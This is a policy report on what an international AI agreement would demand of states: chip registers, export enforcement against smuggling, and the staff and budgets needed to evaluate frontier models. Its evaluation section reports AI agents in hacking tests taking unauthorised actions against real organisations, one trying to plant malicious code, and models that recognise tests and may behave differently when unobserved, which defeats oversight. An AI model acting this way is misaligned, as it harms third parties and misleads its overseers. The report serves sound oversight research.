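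### How many states would have anything to register?

The United States would have by far the longest register. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Weaknesses in customs data also affect these estimates. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's capacity.

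That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the other countries would share roughly three million, which is more than enough to hide a few large training runs.

Public cloud services are the best starting point for counting the countries that have AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the global market. It found 225 cloud regions (groups of large linked data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and 24 of the countries had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. An earlier pilot study in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counted 187 cloud regions in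 39 economies in 2023, but that figure includes regions with no AI chips.

Hawkins and colleagues also ask who owns the data centres and which country's companies supply the chips. Thousands of the chips on a state's territory may belong to an American or Chinese company, and the government would need that company's cooperation to register them.

Thirty-three is a minimum because it leaves out smaller cloud companies and everything that universities, banks, telephone companies and armies own themselves. The true number must be far higher at a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. More than a hundred countries have economies above $20 billion a year, and in most of them a $500,000 purchase by one of these institutions would be unremarkable. Newer hardware also makes the threshold easier to reach, since a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips provides about 18 H100-equivalents.

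Under the draft, 80 to 130 states would probably have at least one covered cluster, and most of them would have only a few. If the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents, the number of states might be 20 or 30. These are rough guesses, and the only way to improve them would be to start registering chips.

### What governments collect already

The European Union probably has the most useful existing rule, though its purpose is to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database once a year. They report the site's floor area, its electricity and water use, what happens to the waste heat, and its server and storage capacity. They do not have to report which AI chips they have, how many, where the chips came from or who rents them. Data centres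 that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would power nearly 400 chips, about 24 times the draft's threshold. A European authority could use the database as a list of addresses for its first visits, but it would have to find smaller sites without such a list.

The EU's AI Act tracks models rather than chips. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes clear that it will. This rule applies to models on the European market wherever the chips are, so the Commission may hear about a training run in a country whose own government knows nothing about it.

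The United States briefly came closer to a chip register. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the existence, location and total power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had survived, the reporting rule would have covered only a few enormous sites that satellites can already see.

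### Why the threshold would have to keep falling

A register with a fixed threshold becomes less useful every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C operations today will take C ÷ g^t operations after t years. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that g is about three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about six. The difference between these estimates compounds each year. The table shows how many H100s would be needed in later years to match what 10,000 can do today in the same amount of time.

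| Years from now | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 120 | 8 |

At the faster rate, work that today needs a cluster large enough for satellites to find would, in four years, need only a cluster too small to be declared under the draft. The limits on training would weaken in the same way. A model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would need less than 10^22 after about two and a half years, so a developer could train it on two servers in under three weeks without asking permission.

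This probably overstates the danger from very small clusters. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to train a model of about 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with the usual methods. Many frontier models are much larger. Developers also find better methods by running experiments on large clusters, so a treaty that restricted those clusters, or the research itself, would slow the decline. The trend comes from an industry working as fast as it can without such restrictions.

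Medium-sized clusters are a more realistic worry. Scher and colleagues point out that many models near the frontier in 2025 took only slightly more computing than their limit of 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. At the speed assumed here, 1,000 H100s could do the larger of those runs in about five months, so an inspector who expected it to need an enormous new data centre could easily miss it.

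An agreement that aims to hold capabilities at a fixed level therefore has to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction brings in clusters that are harder to find. Recording new chips from the factory onwards, including those in small groups, would be much cheaper than searching for them five years later.

### What it might cost

This is a rough estimate of the staff and budget a registry office would need in a country with 100 covered clusters. It rests on assumed workloads, and a real office could easily need half or twice as much. Two inspectors spend two days on each site once a year, travel included, which takes 400 working days. Reviewing four reports a year from each site, at half a day each, adds 200. If customs entries, sales records and electricity bills also produce 300 leads a year that do not match the register, each takes a day at a desk, and a third also need a visit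 as long as the annual one. These leads add 700 days. The total is 1,300 days, or between six and seven full-time people. With a director, a lawyer, a customs specialist and two people to run and protect the database, the office has about 12 staff. At $70,000 each, plus $400,000 for travel and secure computers, it costs about $1.2 million a year, and perhaps twice that where salaries are high.

The first 120 days would take 14 inspectors instead of six or seven, because all the initial visits and leads would fall into about 80 working days. A country could borrow the extra people from another ministry or another member state.

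A country with five clusters would need perhaps four people and a little under $400,000 a year, mostly because someone has to write the rules, keep records and follow up leads even when there is little to find. That is less than the price of the 16 H100s at the threshold. The estimate excludes compensation to owners, the cost of moving chips and continuous monitoring of how they are used.

Most of the work in the larger office depends on the number of sites and hardly at all on their size. If a lower threshold raised the number of clusters from 100 to 1,000, the authority would need 65 inspectors and analysts under the same assumptions, unless it visited most sites less than once a year.

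## How would a state stop AI chips from being smuggled out?

To keep its chip register accurate, a state has to control what leaves the country as well as inspect the sites that hold chips. A research centre could have all 2,000 of its chips in place when inspectors visit on Monday, and 500 of them could be on a plane by Friday. Smugglers will not give the 14 days' notice that MIRI's draft requires.

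Most of what governments know about controlling AI chips comes from US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it has pressed other countries to stop traders from passing the chips on to China. An AI agreement might have quite different rules, especially if China joined, but its members would need the same kinds of officials to enforce them.

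### The chain of export enforcement

Export enforcement consists of several tasks, usually spread over a trade ministry, the customs service, the police and the courts.

| Task | What officials do | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Define which chips and servers need permission to leave | Customs officers have no reason to stop a correctly labelled shipment |
| Licensing | Decide who may export, to whom and for what use | Exporters get permission by filling in a form |
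| Transit and re-export rules | Require permits for goods that are passing through, or that arrived legally and are leaving again | Smugglers route chips through the country |
| Customs targeting | Choose which few shipments to open | Only honest traders apply for permits |
| End-user checks | Visit buyers before and after delivery | A shell company orders the chips and sends them on |
| Investigation | Trace payments, owners and earlier shipments | Officers seize one shipment and the network sends another |
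| Prosecution | Fine or imprison the people responsible | Smugglers treat seizures as a business cost |
| Cooperation with other states | Share names, serial numbers and evidence | Each country sees only its own part of the route |

Smuggling can succeed if a state neglects any one of these tasks. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with paperwork that lied about who would use them. The United States has a detailed control list, a licensing office and experienced prosecutors. If the allegations are true, the shipments still got through because nobody found out in time that the paperwork was false. In this case and others like it, investigators worked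 out the route from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had gone.

American export controls work only if someone can check on buyers after the sale and notice chips passing through third countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do either. American lawmakers drafted the Chip Security Act to make chips report their location, but until that works reliably, officials in the countries along the route have to do much of the checking.

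### Malaysia's permits and seizures

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country.

The new rule led to seizures. On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 server units containing advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components". They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, which made up the mislabelled $12.2 million shipment mentioned earlier. Customs officials blame one syndicate for both shipments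 and at least three other cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October shipments alone come to 102 million ringgit, so the others may have been small.

Both shipments were on their way through Malaysia to another Asian country. Neither belonged to a Malaysian data centre, so even a perfect register of the chips installed in Malaysia would not have included them. Officers could seize them because the permit rule covered goods in transit and someone opened the boxes.

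Customs officials have not named the chips in the October shipment, so its computing power can only be estimated. At the standard eight chips per server, the 30 servers held 240 chips. If these were H100s, the shipment could have supplied 10 covered clusters of three servers each. But the servers were worth about $400,000 each, while eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, which suggests the chips were newer. If they were Nvidia's B200s, each server could have been a covered cluster on its own, or all 30 could have formed one cluster equivalent to about 540 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that larger cluster would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight weeks.

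The June units were worth only about $180,000 each, so they may have held older chips or fewer of them.

These seizures show that Malaysian officers can find falsely labelled AI servers, but the detection rate, the share of smuggled servers they catch, is unknown because nobody knows how many are sent. If officers caught $25 million worth in a year, that would be half of a $50 million trade but less than 2 per cent of a $1.6 billion one. The larger figure is the average yearly gap that Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024 and 2025. Most of that period came before the permit rule, and smuggling may have fallen since. A rise in seizures would not reveal the detection rate either, because it could come from better inspections or from more smuggling.

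### The Megaspeed affair

Airport inspections are less useful against a company that imports chips legally and might later move them. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and C4ADS found the company's ownership complex. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and chips and installs them in rented data centres, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026).

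Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Megaspeed has said that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business, and as of late November 2026 there were no reports of criminal charges against it.

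American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang briefly stepped down as head of Nvidia after reports of a relationship with that executive, who had since left Megaspeed.

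Statements reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) soon showed how little information the governments involved had shared. On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Two days later, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the US in their own 2025 inquiry. On 13 November, the Malaysian ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed and said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips brought into the country had left again.

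The American and Singaporean accounts are compatible, because officers can visit a company together without exchanging files, and the Americans had asked Nvidia for its sales records a month before the visit. Nvidia's records would have been especially useful to Malaysia, which does not require a licence to import AI chips and so has no licensing records showing which chips should be in the country.

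Malaysian rules also do not require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent. The American company may therefore know more than the Malaysian government about who uses some of the machines in these data centres.

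An exit permit helps only if officials notice when chips leave without one. If Malaysia also recorded serial numbers on arrival, officials could discover missing chips without having to catch them at the airport. If more than a third of an importer's chips were gone, as the reports about Megaspeed imply, a random check of ten serial numbers would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would have to cover all the importer's sites in the country, and the importer would need paperwork for any chips it had lawfully moved.

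### What the affair cost Malaysia

The US government responded with new rules, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer qualifies as American-owned, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies companies headquartered in China with computing above a cut-off equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. This second rule covers remote rental, which customs checks cannot stop.

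Malaysia announced its own review of past shipments on the same day (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Later that month the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for any item under American export rules and should expect a refusal. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

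Lenders pulled back before anything had been proven. By 13 November about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, banking executives told Teoh, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, had lost an eighth of its market value, or about $1.3 billion, in a few days. On 24 November DayOne, a data centre operator, began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, which had leased 18 megawatts from it (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg). Eighteen megawatts is enough to power about 13,000 H100s, by the rule of thumb used earlier.

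Data centres made up 44 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, so a long pause would be expensive. A few dozen inspectors would cost very little by comparison. Better records would have let the government say on 10 November how many of the chips were still in the country, though they might not have spared Malaysia the new American rules, which also cover Brazil and followed a political scandal in Washington.

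### Rich states miss smuggled chips too

The United States has far more resources for this work than most countries, but its officials say they cannot keep up. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, says the bureau had $122 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year, with 299 positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027, and said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". These staff also police American exports of many sensitive goods other than chips.

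The bureau is already growing. Its enforcement side had $87 million in 2025, according to Peters (2026), who heads it. The bureau had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), though that figure may not count quite the same jobs as Kessler's 25. The bureau requested $303 million for the whole agency in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress enacted $235 million, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. Money may not be the only problem, since GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

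In one smuggling case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about twenty times the enforcement unit's annual budget.

Estimates of the total vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, based on two methods. Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips inside China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave reasonably close medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, although both depend on some of the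 same press reports.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from known cases by assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, with anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. That assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on a measured detection rate for chips. It also counts cases that investigators or journalists discovered long after the chips had left, so the share that customs officers stop must be lower.

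The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the list of cases. If the allegations are even half right, a country with few inspectors could stop more smuggling by regularly visiting a handful of very large buyers than by searching thousands of parcels. The list probably understates small-scale smuggling, though, because journalists and prosecutors prefer big cases.

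American fines are also low for such a profitable trade. Peters told Congress that the maximum is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A trader who buys $10 million worth of servers could make $5 million to $10 million before expenses while risking a $20 million fine. The fine removes the expected profit only if the trader has at least a 25 to 50 per cent chance of paying it. Prison and confiscation are stronger deterrents, but American courts have trouble reaching a broker in another country, so that country has to be willing to prosecute.

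### How good is good enough?

A standard for joining the agreement would be more useful if it started from the number of chips needed for a serious violation, rather than requiring that a state have no smuggling at all. A no-smuggling requirement would exclude the United States.

Suppose that somebody wants to smuggle out 10,000 chips, in eight-chip servers, with 30 servers to a shipment as in the October case. That takes about 42 shipments. If customs officers open a random 5 per cent of shipments and recognise what they find, the chance that they catch at least one is

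1 − 0.95^42 ≈ 88 per cent.

The same officers would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching someone who sent three servers, enough for a covered cluster, in one shipment. If a smuggler sent the 10,000 chips in five very large shipments, the chance of catching any of them would be only 23 per cent, unless their size made the officers suspicious. Real officers don't choose shipments at random, and good tips would improve their chances considerably. But catching one of the 42 shipments stops the operation only if investigators find the people behind it.

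A customs service could therefore be good enough for an agreement about very large training runs but far too weak for one about university-sized clusters. The same service could also become inadequate as training methods improve. If better methods cut the number of chips needed from 10,000 to 1,000, the smuggler would need only about four shipments, and officers would have to open about 40 per cent of all shipments to keep the same chance of catching at least one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, likewise predicts that costs will rise as the threshold falls, because more people will be able to break the rules.

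Members could not measure each other's smuggling directly, so they would have to judge one another on what they can observe, such as whether a state's permit law covers goods in transit, how many shipments its officers open, whether it visits large importers, and how quickly it reports missing chips. Malaysia in late 2026 would do well on transit coverage but poorly on any test of what it knows about chips after they arrive.

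Such a standard should also set a deadline for answering other members' requests and passing on evidence, which would put duties on the stronger states as well. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed, at least 22 months after the American investigation began in 2024.

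## What does it take to evaluate a frontier AI model, and must every member be able to?

Registers and export controls deal with chips, but an agreement that requires AI models to be tested before release also needs people who can evaluate them. MIRI's draft assigns that work to an international body. Under a milder agreement, members might have to do some of it themselves.

Model evaluation covers what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To measure an ability such as hacking, evaluators set the model a task and see how far it gets. To study behaviour, they create a situation in which the model could cheat or deceive its user, and watch what it does. They check safeguards by asking for help with something the model should refuse. Building any of these tests takes far more skill than running them.

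| Part of the work | Running an existing test | Building a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The version under test, often with its safeguards off | Earlier models to try the test on |
| Secure premises | Computers that the model cannot get out of | The same, plus protection for the test itself |
| Test design | Installing it and checking the settings | Months of specialist work |
| Computing | Often a few thousand dollars | Many trial runs |
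| Human comparison | None, if the builders did it | Professionals who attempt the same task |
| Subject experts | Someone who can spot an odd result | Hackers, biologists or chemists who know what a dangerous ability looks like |
| Interpretation | What the score means for this model | What any score could reveal about danger |

### A hacking test at $168 a run

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, gives a good example of this difference. It describes the institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, so the model had to discover its own way in.

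OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run.

At the median price, the 12 runs cost about $2,000. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked on it with a specialist firm, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If the work occupied ten specialists at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, they would have cost about $830,000, some 400 times as much as the runs.

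Then the models solved the range the first time anyone used it. The institute's chief executive wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. The range can still show whether another developer's model has reached the same ability, which is mainly what many members of an agreement would want to know. But it can no longer measure how much further the best models have advanced. Anyone who wants to follow the frontier has to keep building harder tests, so the $830,000 becomes a regular expense.

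Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. The 12 successes are strong evidence that the model can take over a well-protected network from a foothold inside, but much weaker evidence that it can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

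Repeating the test elsewhere might not have exposed the mistake. A second country that installed the same files would have given the model the same extra access and probably recorded the same 12 successes. To catch an error like this, someone has to examine the setup and know what it should have been.

### Access, premises and people

The British institute gets models before release because companies choose to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand them, and they think this arrangement is under threat. Access can also be brief. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on the 17th. Another government wanting to repeat the test before launch would have had only days to do so.

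A domestic law would give most states little more access than goodwill does. A country with no frontier developer has no domestic company to compel, and it can only threaten to keep a foreign company's product off its market. An agreement could instead require the states that have developers to obtain the model for the evaluators the members choose.

Secure premises matter because the tests can do damage. In late July 2026 the institute gave AI agents open internet access during hacking tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened controls on internet access,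 added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing resumed about two months later.

The institute has not published what those changes cost. Several of its teams worked on them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A country without an agency like that would have had to stop for longer or accept the risk. Zero Energy ran with no internet access, which is safer but less like a real attack.

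Human comparison groups help evaluators interpret a score. If a model takes 15 hours to break into a network, evaluators want to know whether a professional would need ten hours or ten weeks. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that professionals needed about 20 hours for The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range. At $150 an hour, testing ten professionals on it would therefore cost about $30,000, or 15 times as much as the Zero Energy runs. Zero Energy took five months to build, which some coverage mistook for the time a human would need to solve it.

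These comparisons also go out of date. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Once a model beats all the professionals, the comparison no longer shows how dangerous it is.

Subject experts are harder to hire by the hour. A hacking test has a clear result, because the model either gains control of the network or doesn't. But evaluators can't let someone make a pathogen to test a model's instructions, so biologists have to judge from partial evidence, such as how well people do on harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. They also have to know which missing step would stop an amateur. Tests like this have no standard price. A small country may have several people able to do the work, but they probably already have jobs in hospitals and universities.

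### What national institutes spend

Britain's institute is the best documented. Its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), listed £66 million for it in the 2025/26 budget year and planned then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, or $161 million, for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The announcement gives no period for this money, but spread over four years it would raise the planned annual budget by half.

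The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, whose cost is not included in its £66 million annual budget. An institute with the same budget in a country without such machines could do less.

Hiring is difficult even in London. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic civil service salary and contributes nearly 29 per cent of that salary to a pension, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it still pays less than the private sector. It can employ people of almost any nationality in technical jobs, though the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years of residence in Britain. A small state with a similar rule would exclude most of the foreign specialists it hoped to attract.

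Australia is a more realistic comparison for most countries. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025 with $29.9 million over four years, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. If those are Australian dollars, that is about US$5 million a year, or roughly a sixteenth of what Britain planned before the October increase. The institute advises the government, and no AI law supports its work, but it has an agreement with Anthropic for joint safety evaluations, alongside the American, British and Japanese institutes.

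Public figures for several others are older and measure different things. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on regulation and industrial policy. In 2022 Singapore gave S$50 million to a university research centre that became its AI safety institute two years later. India's national AI programme of 2024 set aside about 200 million rupees, then worth $2.5 million, for "safe and trusted AI" over five years. Kenya takes part in international testing, but no budget for a Kenyan testing institute appears to be public.

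### Why money does not settle what a result means

A government can rent much of what it needs to run a test. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made ranges, which the company will host and operate. The institute's test suites took thousands of hours to build, but somebody with the files and the right access could run them in days. The expertise to interpret the results is much harder to buy, and interpretation has become more difficult because some models recognise when they are being tested.

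OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give evaluators the answer they hope for and then act differently with customers. In the AI Security Institute's tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

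Considering the possibility is not the same as changing behaviour because of it. But suppose a model would deceive its users in 5 per cent of some kind of real task, and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96 per cent of the time, evaluators will see deception in only

0.04 × 5% = 0.2 per cent

of their runs. An evaluator who pays for 10,000 runs instead of 1,000 will get a more precise estimate of 0.2 per cent, and will be no closer to 5.

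The problem is smaller for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it treated the network as real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have held back, or the evaluators might have given it too little time or a poor prompt. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or a better prompt. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability is therefore usually easier to trust than evidence that it lacks one, which is awkward for an agreement that lets developers release a model once it has passed.

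Evaluators can make tests more realistic, because small inconsistencies in the data or tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. They can also watch what the model does during training and inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. That requires far more access than a few days with the finished model. It also relies on monitoring, which companies now commonly do by using one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers expected.

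Results so far are discouraging for a government that is short of experts and hopes to have an AI model judge the evidence for it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that even qualified humans would agree with the experts only 77 per cent of the time.

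Reading an evaluation report differs from choosing between research proposals because the report has numbers and a setup that somebody can check. An AI model could probably spot an arithmetic mistake or a missing control. But it would be unwise to let a model decide whether a test measured the right thing, particularly if the company being tested made that model.

### How much should each member be able to do?

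A member could have one of three levels of ability:

- **Running evaluations:** it builds its own tests, gets access to new models and produces original results.
- **Reproducing results:** it takes a test that someone else built, runs it independently and finds out whether the answer holds.
- **Questioning results:** it reads the report, the settings and the logs well enough to notice what is missing, and can press the evaluators for an explanation.

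One reason to make every member run evaluations is independence. A state that relies entirely on British or American testers has to accept their judgement about British or American companies, and perhaps about its own. A Lowy Institute article makes a related argument that a country hosting frontier developers might go easy on them or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods, while a country without any, such as Australia, has little reason to do either. The article concedes that Beijing would not see Australia as fully neutral because of its alliance with the United States. Members also know things that a foreign evaluator may miss, such as how a model responds in a local language or what it reveals about the control system of a local dam.

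But requiring every member to run original evaluations would make the agreement more exclusive and less safe. There are too few people to staff the institutes. If 100 members each built one with 60 technical staff, they would need 6,000, more than Scher and colleagues estimate all the top AI companies employ. Thieves would also have a hundred teams to target, each holding models with their safeguards switched off, and the July incident happened at one of the most experienced institutes in the world.

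Reproducing results is cheaper, and it guards against carelessness and fraud. It works best when the second team sets up its own test instead of copying the first team's installation, as the Zero Energy error shows. It also needs enough runs. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true success rate is above about 78 per cent. Three out of three would imply only that it is above 37 per cent, so a second team that did too few runs could neither confirm nor contradict the original result.

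But a result needs only two or three independent reproductions, and a fiftieth would add almost nothing. Each team that reproduces a result needs the same sensitive access as the original testers. A sensible agreement would require several teams that answer to different governments to reproduce a result, but would not require every member to do so.

Every member has a good claim to be able to question results, because evaluations may decide which models its companies can sell or use and whether it should accuse another member of breaking the rules. An official with this ability would have asked about Zero Energy where in the network the model started, whether anyone was defending the network, and how the tested version differed from the one OpenAI released. (OpenAI told reporters that it launched the model with tighter safeguards.) Asking these questions requires someone who has worked on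 evaluations and knows where they go wrong, but it doesn't require the ability to build a cyber range.

Even with this modest requirement, three officials may be no match for an institute of more than 100 specialists, and a government that wanted to delay a decision could keep asking questions indefinitely. A time limit on questions would prevent most of the delay. Ensuring that the officials are competent would be harder, but the coalition could test whether they can find a known error in an old evaluation report.

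Even skilled officials can't judge results without the evidence. Nobody could have found the setup error from a summary like "12 out of 12", which is all that parties might receive under MIRI's draft. If an agreement expects members to judge results, it has to let their officials read the settings and a sample of the logs, perhaps in a secure room, with any instructions for making weapons removed.

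### A yearly budget for each level

These budgets assume that a technical specialist costs $200,000 a year and any other employee $100,000, including pensions and office space. Both figures would be lower in many countries, although people who can evaluate frontier models can often find work abroad.

| | Question results | Reproduce results | Build and run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 3 | 12 | 60 |
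| Other staff | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Staff cost | $700,000 | $3.2 million | $16 million |
| Use of models | $20,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Secure premises and computers | $50,000 | $800,000 | $5 million |
| Outside experts, test-building and human comparisons | $130,000 | $750,000 | $8 million |
| **Total** | **$900,000** | **$5 million** | **$30 million** |

The middle column's figure for model use is based on the Zero Energy price of $168 a run. Testing six new models a year, with 20 tests per model and 12 runs per test, takes 1,440 runs and costs about $240,000. That is little more than the cost of one specialist, and many tests are much shorter than a 15-hour hacking exercise. The AI Security Institute has also released optstop, a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

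A team that reproduces results would cost about as much as Australia's whole institute. The $30 million for building tests is a little over a third of what Britain planned to spend before its October increase, so it would probably buy a narrower programme, such as hacking and one other subject. The estimates for premises and outside experts are the least certain, because institutes rarely publish those costs separately.

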